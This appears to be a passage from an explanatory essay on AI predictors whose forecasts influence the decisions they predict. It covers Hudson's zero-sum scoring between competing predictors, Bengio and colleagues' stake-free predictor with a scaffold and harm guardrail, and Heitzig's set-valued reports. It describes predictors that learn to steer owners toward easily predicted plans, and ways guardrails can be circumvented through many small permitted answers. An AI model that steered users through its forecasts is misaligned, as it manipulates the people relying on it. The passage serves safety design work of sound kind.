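Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors. Each receives its ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the owner towards an easily predicted plan, its rivals can predict that plan more easily too, so it gains no advantage.

The table shows how this works with two predictors and the two plans above. For each plan, the owner believes whichever prediction is more favourable, a rule Hudson calls optimistic. Any prediction not mentioned is honest.

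| Reports | Plan chosen | First predictor's expected reward | Second predictor's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| First says 20% for plan A | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| First says 60% for plan B | B | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both say 20% for plan A | B | 0 | 0 |

A predictor loses if it is the only one that misreports. If both understate plan A, neither loses anything, but either could then gain 0.22 by reporting truthfully, because the owner would switch to plan A and the other predictor would be left with a bad forecast.

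Hudson proves that with this scoring and the optimistic rule, the owner takes her best action in every equilibrium, and all the predictors are honest about that action. An equilibrium here is a set of reports in which no predictor can do better by changing its own. The predictors gain nothing by lying about the actions she doesn't take, although small errors there don't always lower their scores. Another theorem shows that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee. A scoring system is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional predictions unless someone designed it to.

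The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Real predictors make mistakes, and the optimistic rule makes some of those mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of a hundred worthless plans, a single predictor had about an 87% chance of overrating at least one. With two predictors that err independently, the chance that at least one plan is overrated rises to about 98%, and the owner believes the higher figure each time.

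The decision maker could average the predictions instead, and Hudson proves that this works for two predictors if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. In a large group, one honest predictor may not be able to change the decision. If 30 predictors all say 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B, one of them couldn't make plan A look better on average even by switching to 100% for A and 0% for B, so several would have to change their reports together.

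Hudson also tested competition in the simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. In one version, a network competed against a fixed copy of itself that made identical predictions. In another, the program randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different predictions, which competed with each other. Under both methods, predictions became more accurate, both for the chosen actions and across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving after results under ordinary training had levelled off.

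For networks that had already learned to steer, competing against an identical copy worked about as well as training on historical data. Competition between different predictions removed the steering faster and more completely. Results were similar with squared error, averaged predictions and more than two predictors. This is good evidence that the method works when predictors disagree a little, a case the theorem doesn't cover, but the environment was small and artificial. Hudson suggests testing on real-world data as a next step.

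The competition removes the predictors' reward for steering the owner, but their predictions still influence her because she acts on them. It also makes unusual answers more likely to reach her, because a rival gains by revealing a risky new venture that a single predictor would gain by hiding. Hudson shows that she could search a very long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which would take about 40 comparisons for a trillion plans.

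A prediction can still influence the result if the owner describes her actions too vaguely. Hudson's example is a professor who asks about restaurants but not dishes. A forecast that he won't enjoy his lunch might lead him to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true. A pessimistic forecast for "take the gamble" could lead the owner to put less money into it, so she would also have to specify the budget and what her investors will read.

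### Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues try to remove the reward for influence from training. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating broad initial assumptions on those records.

The records keep claims separate from facts. If the owner told investors in March that profits would double, the record includes only the fact that she said so, and the predictor has to estimate whether it was true. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will teach the predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating them, including their goals and deceptions.

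The ban on rewarding a predictor for the effects of its published answers covers the training objective, each update and the choice between trained versions. For example, a developer couldn't give ten versions to different customers and keep the one with the most accurate live forecasts. The results of published forecasts may still be used as records to train a later predictor, so the slow feedback from retraining remains, but it doesn't reward influence.

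One of their examples shows why accuracy isn't enough. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the announced probability, as long as the announced probability is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, so a predictor could push the number towards a target ten steps above the start by announcing 75% whenever the number was below the target and 25% whenever it was above.

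The ideal predictor they aim for satisfies a formal condition that excludes this policy. Roughly, it must treat futures that were equally likely beforehand in the same way, so if it pushes the number up from five steps below the start, it must push it down from five steps above. The condition rules out steering toward a target on one side of the start, but it still allows steering the number back to the start from both sides.

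The predictor must also treat its own published answers as interventions. Suppose past forecasts of zero profit mostly went to failing firms. A predictor that treated its own forecast of zero as ordinary evidence would infer that the owner's firm was probably failing too. A predictor that treats the forecast as an intervention instead makes its estimates as though someone had set the published figure without regard to the firm's health. The figure can then change its estimate of what the owner will do next, but not of how healthy her firm was beforehand.

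Before publishing a probability q, the scaffold, the software around the predictor, checks a *performative consistency constraint*:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Here Q is the predictor's probability for the event y, x is the information it has, and "do" marks an intervention. This is the condition f(P) = P again, but with the predictor's estimate of the reaction function, which could be wrong.

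If the owner asks whether her company will earn more than £10 million, answers of almost 0% and of 60% are both consistent, because she trades as usual if told almost 0% and takes the gamble if told 60%. If the scaffold's written rule is to choose the consistent answer with the lowest predicted chance of bankruptcy, the scaffold will publish the answer near 0%. If no answer is consistent, it can publish the one that comes closest.

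A guardrail then compares the predicted risk of a specified harm if the scaffold publishes the answer with the risk if it publishes nothing. It measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of harm. Suppose a business owner has a 2% chance of bankruptcy if she gets no answer and a 40% chance if she reads "60%". The log-odds rise by about 3.5. A guardrail with a limit of 1 would block that answer, because it allows a 2% risk to rise only to about 5.3%.

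Several permitted answers can still add up to a large risk. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of bankruptcy by 0.5 would take its probability from 2% to about 75%, even though the guardrail would allow each one. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that the total effect is acceptable. They mention a risk budget for the whole period as one remedy.

Their safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount compared with publishing nothing. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how badly they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. Then,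 at every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous within each group, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is short because the hard questions are about C and R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training points towards those errors. They accept that nobody can calculate either number in practice.

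They imagine a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, where harming each user takes 100 wrongly approved replies. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors probably wouldn't be independent. A network that wrongly approves one harmful reply may approve thousands of similar ones for the same reason.

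The argument also applies poorly to self-confirming predictions. A forecast that a bank run is 90% likely can cause the run even if the predictor makes no error, so the rarity of coordinated errors doesn't prevent this. Safety then depends on the guardrail and on the rule for choosing between consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues also exclude misuse, honest mistakes from too little data, and several predictors that interact. They don't give a complete method for sorting records into claims and facts, and they report no tests of a working system.

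If developers followed its training rules, the proposal would remove the reward for influence, but the predictions would still influence people. Unusual answers can still appear, and human-written rules in the scaffold determine whether the owner sees them. Those rules are easier to inspect than a preference hidden in a network.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig wants to remove the choice between consistent answers as well. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set.

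The oracle's set of probabilities must remain correct however people use it. If a reader narrows the set to any part and acts on that part, the resulting probability must still be in the set. Every value in the set must also be the result of some such reading, or a limit that these results approach. This requirement prevents the oracle from always reporting "somewhere between 0 and 1".

For the founder's start-up, the calculation builds a set of probabilities, starting with 0.4, the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. It then adds the chance of success if the oracle announces 0.4, which is about 0.31. Next it adds the results of announcing 0.31 alone and of announcing both values together, and it continues in the same way. Heitzig uses the Knaster-Tarski theorem to prove that a smallest self-consistent set always exists.

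The calculation depends on how the founder would react to a range. Heitzig assumes that she responds to its midpoint, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance of success towards 0.4. If the oracle told her "0.1 to 0.9", her chance would be about 0.41.

The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. Of the three self-confirming answers (0.1, 0.8 and 0.9), it contains only 0.1, because corrections that start at 0.4 lead down to 0.1.

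Heitzig also offers an even-handed rule, which starts with the baseline and all the self-confirming single answers. In this example it gives the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The founder learns that a very good outcome is possible, but the range is so wide that it hardly helps her plan.

With no forecast, the company owner earns £100,000 on average. A forecast of £100,000 leaves that unchanged, so the smallest set contains only £100,000 and leaves out both the closure of her firm and the gamble. The even-handed set must include £0, £100,000 and £10 million. She would see from it that an outcome a hundred times better than usual was possible, and might look for it, much as she would after reading a forecast of £10 million alone.

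But the smallest set doesn't always leave out extreme outcomes. Suppose the donor who gives £1 more than the forecast, up to £2 million, would give £1 million without a forecast. Each time the forecast is corrected to match his gift, he gives £1 more, until he reaches £2 million. A version of Heitzig's rule that reports intervals would therefore report "£1 million to £2 million", assuming that his gift after hearing a range lies between the gifts he would make after hearing the figures in it. For the donor who gives £1 less than the forecast, it would report "nothing to £1 million". The rule leaves out a distant self-confirming value when corrections from the baseline don't lead there, however good or bad that value is.

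The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline. If the founder's chance without a forecast were 0.85 instead of 0.4, the interval version would give a range from 0.85 to 0.9, under the same assumption about ranges. A firm with poor prospects would get a pessimistic set even if a forecast of a much better outcome would also prove correct once made.

Heitzig's design deliberately leaves the influence in place. It removes the reward for influence if the network inside it only estimates what would follow each possible report, and training never adjusts the network based on which set the rule selects. People still decide how to act on a range, so if the founder's investors read "0.1 to 0.9" and all act as though the answer were 0.9, they make 0.9 the correct answer.

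Heitzig's rule could also help Bengio and colleagues' scaffold choose between consistent answers, although the rule gives a set and the scaffold publishes one answer. A set might be more useful than a single figure for a guardrail, which could judge an answer by the highest probability of harm in the set and refer the decision to a person when the range was too wide.

The largest practical difficulty is learning how people would react to sets that nobody has published. If the answers are whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible ranges, counting single values, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets. Each answer from the oracle shows how people react to only one of them. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the other reactions, and the estimates are likely to be worst for startling answers that nobody has had a reason to give.
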